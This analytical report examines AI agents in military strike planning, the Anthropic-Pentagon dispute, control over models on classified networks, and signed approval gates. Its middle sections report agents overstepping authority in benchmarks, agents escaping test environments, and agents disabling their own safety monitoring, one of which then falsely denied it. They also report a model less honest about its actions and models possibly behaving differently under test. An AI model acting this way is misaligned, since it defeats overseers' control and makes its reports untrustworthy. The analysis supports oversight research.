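In every run, the agent could ask a simulated user questions, and the user turned down any proposal outside the agent's authority. Agents asked before finishing in 31.8% of runs, but this varied widely by model. Claude Sonnet 5 asked most often, in 45.6% of its runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often, in 8.3%. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs where they asked and 21.6% of the runs where they didn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, scaffold, reasoning effort and subject, although asking may partly be a sign of a careful run rather than its cause.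 The 14.0% rate is still high for agents that had just consulted the user, possibly because they had asked about something else.

Models also stop to ask less often when they carry out a task than when they only judge a proposed action. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) showed ten models proposed actions and let them choose between acting, asking permission, requesting information and refusing. The models then carried out 48 of the same scenarios as tasks with simulated tools. All ten asked less often in the tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask permission in 47.5% of its judgments but ended only 4.2% of its tasks with a question, and Gemini 3.6 Flash went from 40.0% to 6.7%.

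The two versions differed in several ways, and the experiment can't show which difference caused the drop. For instance, the tasks didn't mention permission, and the model had to choose the action itself. A planning agent would often be in that position. Asking a model whether a finished strike message needs approval would be a poor test of what the model does in the middle of a task.

People don't agree on the right answers either. Three computer science students labelled Pochampally's 156 scenarios and all agreed on only 79. For actions that the user didn't request, the models were usually stricter than the students.

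### Training agents to request approval

An agent has some advantages over a chat model. It can search a log of approvals, look up who is on duty, read earlier orders and ask a question before it acts. These steps can make approved and unapproved cases look more different to the model, which raises D, the limit on what any refusal can achieve. Developers can also directly reward an agent in training for stopping when it lacks permission.

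OpenAI's results suggest that this training works. After some of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the company built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour.

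One limit that OpenAI lists for its results is that models may behave differently when they suspect a test. Transformer, an AI news publication, was sceptical of the company's claim after Astra quickly misbehaved in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute noted that Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, so it might have acted differently in the real world. But the institute added that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before exceeding their authority.

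The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but withheld it. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the model had fallen short on safety.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was worse than its predecessor in two areas, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, Wall Street Journal, 2026). It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it had trouble with "scope authorization", meaning that it would push ahead without asking the user for permission.

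GPT-6.1 Astra was also better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. Training for that may have made it less likely to stop and ask, though this is a guess. The case shows that a new version of a model can be more capable than the last but worse at staying within its authority, so an armed force that had tested one version would have to test the next. It also shows that developers can detect the problem before release, at least when it is large enough.

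In October, OpenAI disclosed two incidents involving agents working inside the company. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an agent that was told not to send messages while it searched a chat history, and later treated that instruction as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to the security team. Another agent, which was moving a program to match a reference version, removed the program's monitoring and then told the user that it hadn't. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) identifies the second agent's model as GPT-6 Astra, which had scored 0% on OpenAI's test.

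Both agents had considered whether the monitoring should stay, so forgetting about it doesn't fully explain what they did. They read routine instructions as permission that nobody had given. A planning agent could likewise read an instruction to have the strike message "ready to go by six" as permission to send it. The false denial also means that an officer can't rely on an agent's account of whether it had approval. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. A couple of incidents can't show how common such mistakes are.

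The best counter-evidence comes from tests of rules that leave little to interpret. Pochampally gave three models written policies that determined the correct decision, and they scored between 97.3% and 100%. All six errors were unnecessary questions. In 17 further decisions from a simulated shop with working tools, none of the models attempted an unauthorised action. The cases were short and mostly artificial, and some unauthorised transactions still occurred under a written confirmation policy in OpenAI's harder office tasks, described earlier. Even so, "never send a message to a firing unit without an approval for that message" is likely to work much better than a general instruction to respect the chain of command.

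The wording of the agent's question also matters. When Pochampally's agents asked a simple permission question and received a fixed "yes", they then acted 97.5% of the time. But nearly half of their questions also offered an alternative, asked about timing or requested information, and a plain "yes" settled those much less reliably. If an agent asks whether to send the order now or wait for another drone pass, an officer who clicks "yes" hasn't clearly approved either option.

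## Who controls the model on classified networks

OpenAI could investigate the agents that interfered with its monitoring because they were working inside the company. A developer has far less information when its model runs on a classified military network, which is cut off from the public internet and open only to people with security clearances.

On a commercial service, the developer usually runs the servers. It can search the traffic for signs of misuse, suspend an account and install a better filter the same day. On a classified network, it may never receive the prompts or the replies. The customer must check new versions before anyone can use them, and few of the developer's staff are allowed to look at the system. The Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before clearing it for Top Secret work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order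 on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin issued the order on 27 August in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. It gives an unusually detailed account of how much control a developer keeps after delivering a model.

The user reports that do reach a developer probably describe excessive refusals much more often than failures to refuse. In 2025, for example, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic learned of the problem and worked with its partners and the government to fix it. Users have a reason to complain when a model refuses their requests, but a headquarters whose model drafted an unapproved strike order has little reason to tell the vendor, and may not have noticed.

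### Four ways to host a model

In a developer-run cloud, the developer operates the model and its filters on servers that the customer reaches over a network. In a customer-run cloud, the developer supplies a finished model, and the armed forces or a contractor operate it without being able to retrain it. A developer can also hand over the weights for the customer to alter. Finally, in edge deployment, a copy of the model runs on a device in the field, such as a drone or a vehicle's computer. The usual division of control is as follows, although a contract can change it:

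| Who can… | Developer-run cloud | Customer-run cloud | Weights handed over | Edge device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the logs | Customer, and cleared developer staff if the contract allows | Customer and its contractor | Customer | Whoever has the device, or the customer once it reconnects |
| Change the system prompt | Customer, though the developer can add its own text | Customer | Customer | Whoever prepares the device |
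| Alter the filters | Developer | Customer or its contractor | Customer | Customer, if the device has room for filters |
| Replace the weights | Developer, perhaps after the customer's tests | Customer, using versions that the developer supplies | Customer | Customer, when it can reach the device |
| Stop the service | Either side | Customer | Customer | Whoever has the device, or the customer over a working link |

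The customer can change the system prompt in all four arrangements, so an approval rule written there always depends on the customer's cooperation. The developer can stop the service or tighten a filter only in its own cloud. In a customer-run cloud, the developer can still rely only on the model's training as a safeguard, and can't see whether it is working. A customer that holds the weights can train the refusals away, as described earlier.

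### What the companies' terms give them

OpenAI chose a developer-run cloud for its classified work. It says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the classifiers and other safeguards it runs around the model, and that it won't supply models without safety training or put its models on edge devices. OpenAI also promises to keep cleared safety researchers "in the loop", but they will help improve the system over time and have no role in approving strikes. The agreement doesn't cover the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), which would need a separate agreement.

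OpenAI says this arrangement will allow it to "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, partly by running and updating classifiers. That requires someone at OpenAI to see what the classifiers flag, and the published terms don't specify who does. Staff could check only a small part of the traffic. If a network handled 100,000 requests a day and each took a minute to review, OpenAI would need more than 200 cleared reviewers working eight-hour days to read them all. Two could review the 1,000 requests that a classifier flagged, but they wouldn't see any violations it missed. Even complete logs would cover only the text that passed through the model, and an officer may approve or reject a strike elsewhere. OpenAI could probably detect some violations of an approval rule this way, but "verify" seems too strong a word.

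Anthropic had much less technical control. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic only supplied the model, either to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter a deployed model or shut it down. Claude Gov had a monitor that gave prompts risk scores, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers tested each new version before approving it for use.

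Anthropic's limits were therefore in its contracts. By January 2026, its usage policy for the Pentagon allowed uses including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Lin called the policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. If someone had connected Claude's target rankings to a drone, Anthropic could have made a legal complaint, but only if it had found out.

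An Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad, the company's only known inquiry of this kind. Press reports in the court record connected this to the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the use. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, still cited the question as one reason to treat the company as a security risk. Developers that can't see how the military uses their models have to ask, and this episode may make other developers reluctant to do so.

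OpenAI claims that other AI labs have "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" for national-security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. Lin's findings support much of this claim for Anthropic. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can intervene in real time, while Claude Gov's monitor only recorded scores. But Claude Gov apparently kept at least some of the safety training, so the usage policy wasn't its only protection.

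In a memo to employees on 27 February, the day before OpenAI published its charge, Amodei described the safety layer in OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater", according to a news article that Lin's order quotes. Both companies' criticisms have some basis. Anthropic's contract prohibited the uses that worried the company but gave it no way to detect them. OpenAI's filters may detect some of those uses, but its contract prohibits little that Pentagon policy doesn't already prohibit.

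Google reportedly gave up more control over its filters. According to press accounts, its classified agreement requires Google to help adjust them at the government's request and gives it no right to veto lawful operations. Google may still run the filters under such terms, but the government has considerable influence over what they block. This could be a sensible way to reduce wrongful refusals, but it would also let the Pentagon ask Google to relax a filter that was correctly stopping unapproved orders.

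The terms of xAI's contract for classified use of its Grok models do not appear to be public. They presumably include the phrase "any lawful use", because in January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put that phrase into every contract for AI services. The terms matter about as much as OpenAI's, because Grok is in use on Maven, a military data platform that Palantir operates.

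### The dispute over "all lawful purposes"

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began in autumn 2025, when they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from December until early March.

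Anthropic's main argument about weapons was that current models are not reliable enough. It told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet be relied on for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that Anthropic was not second-guessing how the Pentagon conducted operations. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI made it possible to monitor Americans in ways that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough.

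The Pentagon held that officials who answer to the president and the public should decide how to fight within the law. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* supports this view and argues that a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that its concerns were understandable but that no vendor would ever have a veto over the department.

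Michael made the practical case with missile defence, arguing that when a missile is minutes away, officers have no time to check whether a company's terms allow them to respond. He said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in military decisions beyond its usage policy.

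Missile defence is a good argument against a limit that depends on a phone call, but a weaker one against a fixed limit that both sides know in advance, because the Pentagon could use a different system for missile defence or negotiate an exception. The example also doesn't explain why the Pentagon needed the right to use Claude in every other kind of autonomous weapon.

At the same meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk, which could bar it from defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, Hegseth announced the label, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon.

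Hegseth formally applied the label on 3 March under two laws. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here." Lin found it hard to reconcile that message with the department's claim that Anthropic was a hostile company and an unacceptable risk.

### What the courts made of the developer's control

The government's account of the danger changed during the litigation. Michael warned in his original memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic submitted evidence that it lacked the access to do this, and the government offered no evidence to contradict it. Government lawyers then argued that the danger was that Anthropic might "poison" future versions before delivering them.

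Judge Lin rejected this argument too. The Pentagon tests each version of the model on the kinds of tasks it plans to use it for, and decides when to install a new version. Lin found that Anthropic's models were no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. She also found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and she struck down one of the two designations.

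The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September. The law in that case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader than the one Lin applied. It covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that the test "turns on what Anthropic does" and requires no bad motive.

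Bot Mutiny recounts that, although Anthropic has no kill switch, the judges in the majority reasoned that it shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". This is especially relevant to refusals because a military that wants to keep up has to install new models, and each one comes with its developer's latest decisions about what to refuse. Testing reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because tests can easily miss a rare refusal.

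*US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) reports that the majority also took seriously the risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. But Anthropic's two disputed limits were contract clauses and could not shut anything down. The concern applies much better to trained refusals, and in principle to every company that trains its models to refuse.

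Both sides also relied on Claude's unpredictability. Anthropic gave it as a reason to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons. At the hearing in May, two judges treated it as a reason for the Pentagon to distrust the product. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If a model is too unpredictable to rely on, it is hard to see why it should be relied on to select targets without a person.

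Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" meant deliberate subversion and deception, and so did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its own restrictions. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided on the request by late November. Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The label under the 2018 law remains in force in the meantime.

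### Replacing a model that refuses

In early March, without waiting for the courts, the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by about the start of September. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that all the work on Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools by early October (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, Prensa Libre, 2026).

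Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than either. He has an interest in presenting the change as a success. But he also gave a reason for using several models that is unrelated to Anthropic's limits. The leading model changes so often, he said, that relying on a single supplier is a mistake. Whatever the buyer's motive, one company's refusal has less effect when the buyer has other suppliers. The White House's June memorandum orders agencies to speed up the adoption of models from several vendors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes this as a hedge against any single company becoming a choke point.

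The same logic applies to refusals of single requests. Suppose staff can send a request to any of k models, and model i refuses an unapproved strike order with probability r_i. If the refusals are independent, the probability that every model refuses is

P(all refuse) = r_1 × r_2 × … × r_k

If three models refuse independently at rates of 95%, 90% and 40%, the chance that all three refuse is about 34%. If they tend to refuse the same requests, the chance can be higher, but it can't exceed 40%, the rate of the most compliant model. An officer who tried all three would therefore get the order drafted at least 60% of the time. Adding a fourth model could lower the chance that all of them refuse, but couldn't raise it.

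Buyers can also choose among models that refuse at very different rates. On the veterans' questions described earlier, one setting of Grok answered more than half, while GPT 5.2 answered almost none. The military versions now in use may behave differently, but a buyer that wanted fewer refusals could choose a more permissive model instead of negotiating with the stricter company.

A company's threat to leave is also weaker when the Pentagon has another model to use. If OpenAI terminated its contract over a violation, the Pentagon could keep working with Grok, which it already runs on the same platform.

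A company whose model is built into many systems has some bargaining power for a while, because the model takes time to replace. Removing Claude took about seven months, and the military kept using it in the meantime. A model that is clearly better than its rivals may keep that power for longer. The government discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model even while fighting the company in court, and Breaking Defense reported that the NSA was using the model under a possible exception to the June memorandum. The military would also find it harder to play companies off against one another if they all had the same limits. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI lab, which could have had that effect, although the military could still have turned to models with public weights.

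### Whether a refusal violates the June memorandum

The White House memorandum NSPM-11 turned the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic into a policy for all suppliers. Under Section 2(c), national-security agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which troops depend, or "materially modify" it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

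The sentence is ambiguous about whether the government's knowledge and approval would permit everything on the list or only modifications. As punctuated, the condition seems to apply only to modifications, so no company would be allowed to have the ability to block or disable a system, even with the government's consent. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* treats approval as covering the whole list, which would leave more room for safeguards that a company runs with permission. That reading is more practical, because any cloud provider can technically switch off its own servers.

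On the narrower view of section 2(c), a trained refusal is allowed because the provision is about companies interfering with a system after delivery. The Council on Foreign Relations sums it up as a ban on "kill switches". A company that has delivered a finished model to a customer-run cloud can no longer make it refuse or comply. The refusals are part of the product, just as a speed limiter is part of a truck, and the government had the chance to test them before accepting the model. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be "steerable", meaning someone can shape their internal behaviour towards a given set of objectives. If one of those objectives is to obey the military's approval rules, refusal training is one way to meet that requirement.

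The broader view is that a refusal prevents use of the system for a task, and that the company decided in advance when this would happen. It makes no difference to an officer who needs the order whether the company made that decision in training last month or at a control panel this morning. The D.C. Circuit's ruling helps this argument. The court was interpreting a different law, but it treated training new versions as a way for a company to deny a product's function, and it didn't require bad intentions. An agency that adopted this view could demand that suppliers remove any refusal the government had not requested.

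The narrower view seems more convincing for refusals that the government knew about when it accepted the model. Section 2(c) restricts what a company "possesses the capability" to do, and a company without access to a model no longer has that capability. The view seems less convincing for a refusal that the company hid, or one so rare that tests missed it, because the government would have approved the model without knowing about the refusal.

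A classifier that the company keeps running is much harder to defend. Suppose OpenAI changes one overnight so that it blocks strike orders with no approval number, and the next morning half of a headquarters' orders no longer go through. OpenAI has prevented use of the system in the ordinary sense. It could reply that its contract allows it to update classifiers, so the government approved such changes in advance, or that a small adjustment isn't "material". An official could answer that the government agreed to updates in February but didn't know about this one.

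OpenAI's claim of full discretion over its safety stack therefore appears to conflict with section 2(c). The agreement is about three months older than the memorandum, and the two sides may have changed it since. Google's reported duty to adjust filters at the government's request fits the new policy better. Surprisingly, the Pentagon's former technical arrangement with Anthropic also fits better, since Anthropic could neither modify a deployed model nor shut it down.

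Contract language may resolve some of the conflict. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, a law firm's summary, presents section 2(c) as a duty for agencies to carry out through their contracts. A clause could require OpenAI to announce each classifier update, let the Pentagon test it, and restore the old version on request. This would protect troops from unexpected changes in the model's behavior. But the government would also be approving the classifier meant to keep it within its own rules, so much would depend on which office gives the approval. An office outside the strike planners' chain of command would have less reason to reject a classifier for slowing the planners down.

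A company is unlikely to lose its contract over a single disputed refusal. The memorandum requires agencies to terminate contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. Agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year. Still, a company can't know how many refusals an official would call a pattern, so it may decide to train its models to refuse less.

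### Whether a cloud model can direct a weapon

OpenAI's terms also rely on where the model runs. The company says the cloud deployment in its contract "would not permit powering fully autonomous weapons, as this would require edge deployment". If that were true, keeping the model in the cloud would prevent the most serious violation of an approval rule, and it would matter less how well the refusals and classifiers worked.

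A cloud model can still send its choice of target to a weapon over a data link. In the earlier example of a target-ranking model connected to an armed drone, the model could run in a data centre thousands of kilometres away. The drone needs only the coordinates and enough onboard software to fly there and attack. Directive 3000.09's definition of an autonomous weapon doesn't depend on the location of the computer that selects the targets.

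The delay would often be harmless. A request and a reply that both travel through a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, spend roughly half a second in transit. If the model takes another four and a half seconds to answer, the total is five seconds:

| Target | Speed | Distance moved in five seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Supply depot | 0 | 0 |
| Truck | 60 km/h | About 83 metres |
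| Incoming missile | 2 km/s | 10 kilometres |

A five-second delay makes no difference to an attack on a depot. If the target is a truck, a weapon with its own sensor could correct for the truck's movement during its final approach. An incoming missile would be far out of position after five seconds, so the last stage of missile defence needs fast software close to the weapon. A large language model would be a poor choice for that job anyway.

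OpenAI's argument is stronger for weapons that must keep operating when an enemy jams their communications. A drone that depends on a distant model can't choose a new target once the link fails, although it could still attack the last target it received. OpenAI could also argue that few armies would want an autonomous weapon that needs a constant connection, because a person could use the same connection to approve each strike.

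That reply works only if jamming is the sole reason to remove the person, and armies may also want to attack more targets than their staff can review. An officer who spends one minute on each target can review 60 an hour, while software could send several thousand images to a cloud model in the same hour. A planner with hundreds of drones and a few officers would have a reason to skip approval even if the links never failed.

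Running the model in OpenAI's cloud has an advantage over edge deployment because every request must pass through servers where the company's classifiers operate. OpenAI also has the technical ability to cut off the service if it discovers a violation. A drone with its own copy of the model offers neither protection. But both protections depend on the classifiers detecting violations, and a request to rank targets looks the same whether its output goes to an analyst or to a weapon.

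## Approval checks built outside the model

Engineers can make approved strike orders distinguishable from unapproved ones with an approval gate that requires something a model cannot produce, such as a signature made with an officer's secret key.

An approval check has to be separate from the software it restrains. In *Agent Authenticator*, Ganesan (2026) analysed five security incidents involving coding agents or developers' passwords and keys. One recurring weakness was that safeguards ran inside the agent, so text that took control of the agent could also disable them. *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (2026) describes a separate verifier for office agents that rejects every command the model proposes, even a correct one, unless the verifier has cryptographically verified both the instructions and the incoming data.

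### One signed approval, step by step

Ganesan designed the system for agents that publish software or operate cloud services, and has not yet fully built it. Adapted to the depot strike, it could work like this:

1. The planning software writes the proposed strike into a record with fixed fields for the target, its coordinates, the weapon, the launching unit and the time window.
2. The officer's own device, separate from the planning server, displays the record. It also computes a hash, a short string that changes completely if anyone alters a single digit of the record.
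3. If the officer approves, a hardware key signs the hash. The secret part of the key never leaves the hardware, so a model that could read every file on the server still couldn't sign anything.
4. The record and signature travel with the order to the weapon interface, which checks them.
5. If every check passes, the interface accepts the target and marks the approval as used. If a check fails or no signature arrives, it blocks the order.

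| Check | What the interface tests | What it would block |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Whether a listed officer's key signed the record | An order with an approval that exists only as text |
| Authority | Whether that officer may approve this kind of target today | A captain's approval where the rules require a colonel's |
| Expiry | Whether the approval is still in date and unused | A second strike on yesterday's approval |
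| Match | Whether the weapon's settings are the ones in the record | An approval for one depot attached to another |

The officer's signature on record r is s = Sign(k, H(r)), where H is the hash and k the secret key. The interface computes H(r′) from the settings r′ that the weapon has loaded, then tests s against that hash with the officer's public key, which can verify signatures but not make them. If r′ differs from r, the test fails. Without this step, faulty software could send the interface the correct record but load different coordinates into the weapon. Ganesan takes a similar precaution with online services, where trusted software, not the model, supplies the address to which each signature applies.

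If the expiry time is too short, approvals for legitimate strikes lapse while the missile unit is moving into position, but if it is too long, the trucks may have left the depot and civilians may have arrived. A weapon that has lost radio contact can still check a signature, because it needs only the public key, but it can't receive notice that the officer has withdrawn the approval.

Ganesan's design also lets a person sign a mandate, which permits certain kinds of action until a set time and lists the actions that still need separate approval. An air-defence officer could sign a six-hour mandate to intercept missiles over a particular area. That would meet the Pentagon's objection that nobody has time to call a company when a missile is minutes away. But a month-long mandate to strike any depot in a province would pass the same checks, even though a person would have exercised almost no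 judgment about each depot.

### Failures the gate removes and failures it leaves

Fine-tuning can change what a model writes, but it can't give the model an officer's key. A mission model that refused nothing would therefore face the same signature check as one that refused often, or as any rival model that staff tried instead. False claims of approval also fail without the key. In the terms used earlier, D is close to 1 at the weapon interface, because approved orders have valid signatures and unapproved ones don't.

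A gate also works when the task is divided into small calls. If the team that removed the officer's message queue had used a gate, every message would have arrived unsigned and the missile unit would have rejected them all. The team would have discovered its mistake in the first exercise.

All this assumes that the gate is the only way to send targets to the weapon. If the crew can also type in coordinates from a radio message, a hurried officer may radio them in and bypass the gate.

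A signature proves who approved a strike, but *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) points out that signatures and logs can't establish in advance that an action will be correct or safe. It proposes that some actions also carry a software-checkable proof that they meet a formal specification. That could work for a rule such as "the newest image is less than 30 days old", but it couldn't establish that a building is empty, because that depends on facts outside the computer.

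The gate also can't detect whether an approval was careful or hurried, and it can't stop its owner from removing it. Ganesan's security analysis excludes approvers who knowingly approve harmful actions and attackers with administrator rights on the machine. An armed force that runs its own gate has those rights, so it could switch the gate off or issue a key to a script. A shutdown would leave a visible gap in the signed log that Ganesan's design keeps, but someone would have to look for it. Proving to outsiders that a gate is installed and switched on is a separate problem.

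### The precedent of nuclear weapons

The United States has long used devices of this kind to control nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a public Department of Defense handbook, describes permissive action links, which prevent arming or launch until someone enters a prescribed code. Crews of land-based missiles and missile submarines need a code sent from outside, so they can't launch on their own.

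Inside the warhead, switches called stronglinks isolate the parts needed for a detonation from electrical energy. Each lets energy through only after it receives its own complex pattern of pulses. Each modern weapon has two independent stronglinks with different patterns, so a flaw in one doesn't also let energy through the other. One of the patterns represents human intent, and the weapon must not store it, so a person has to enter it. Keeping the officer's key away from the planning model applies the same principle.

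The handbook also limits the chance of a premature detonation. Before the weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, that chance must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions. In an accident, before the enabling signals, the limit is one in a million. The refusal rates described earlier fall far short of this reliability.

The two-person rule adds a human check. At least two qualified people must be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, and each must be able to spot an incorrect or unauthorised act. Air Force Global Strike Command says launching a Minuteman III missile takes a "launch vote" from its two-person crew as well as a code. Procedures can also make stopping the default. The European Leadership Network (2025) quotes an Air Force memorandum on the original "fail safe" concept, in which a force already in the air would not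 continue to its target without a specific instruction.

Conventional forces would find such controls harder to work with. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety* (2020) describes a "usability paradox" in which enemies must believe that nuclear weapons are ready for rapid use, but one person or a mechanical fault must not be able to set them off. A nuclear force can accept elaborate procedures because it may never fire, but at a headquarters that approves hundreds of strikes a day, every lost key or broken link would disrupt operations.

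Owners may also weaken a gate to make it easier to use. Blair (2015), a former missile launch officer, says that before 1977 crews unlocked Minuteman missiles by setting a panel to eight zeros, a code they all knew. The Air Force told Congress that no such code had ever enabled a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). If Blair is right, the hardware worked as intended but gave almost no protection against the crews.

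Conventional weapons already have some of the parts needed for an approval check outside the model. A standard US electrical connection between aircraft and weapons includes a "release consent" signal, and a weapon should accept hazardous commands such as arming only when that signal authorises them. The signal doesn't identify who consented. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to have appropriate anti-tamper mechanisms and interfaces that clearly show operators which actions they must take. A signed approval would fit these requirements, but the directive doesn't require one.

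### Eighty-six seconds per target

The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 showed how many approvals an external check might have to handle. US forces used the Maven Smart System, which combines radar signals, drone and satellite images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It also proposed which unit should strike a target and how, as the Pentagon's AI chief explained in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

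US forces used AI to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly that many targets. They put the total at 13,000 strikes over 38 days, and cite a book on Maven that describes a pace of 5,000 targets in one day.

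If n officers are on duty at any moment, N targets need approval each day and each target needs k signatures, the average time for each signature is

t = 86,400 × n / (N × k) seconds

| Officers on duty | 1,000 targets, one signature | 1,000 targets, two signatures | 5,000 targets, one signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | Not possible | 17 seconds |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 7 minutes | 3 minutes |
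| 50 | 72 minutes | 36 minutes | 14 minutes |

For one officer to spend half an hour on each of 1,000 targets within 24 hours, a headquarters would need 21 officers on duty around the clock, or 63 working eight-hour shifts. A large military could supply that many, so the shortage of time is partly a staffing choice. But saving staff is one of Maven's attractions. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that an Army corps using Maven needed 20 people to match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000.

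The 86-second figure assumes a single approver and doesn't measure what anyone did in Iran. Several officers may have worked in parallel, and planners may have reviewed many targets before the war. Supporters of Maven argue that AI makes targeting more accurate and less harmful, which could justify shorter reviews. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence for that claim.

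### How well people check a machine's advice

Time helps only if officers use it to check the recommendation. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. Kahn and colleagues provide the best evidence on it from a military group. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shapes of their wings and tails. They had seven or ten seconds for each aircraft, then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The study compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022.

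In the easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These are percentages of all trials in those rounds, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for other differences. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been thoroughly tested.

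Both groups rejected correct advice in about 44% to 45% of trials. That probably overstates their distrust because, judging by the number of trials, the count seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a participant's first answer, leaving nothing to change.

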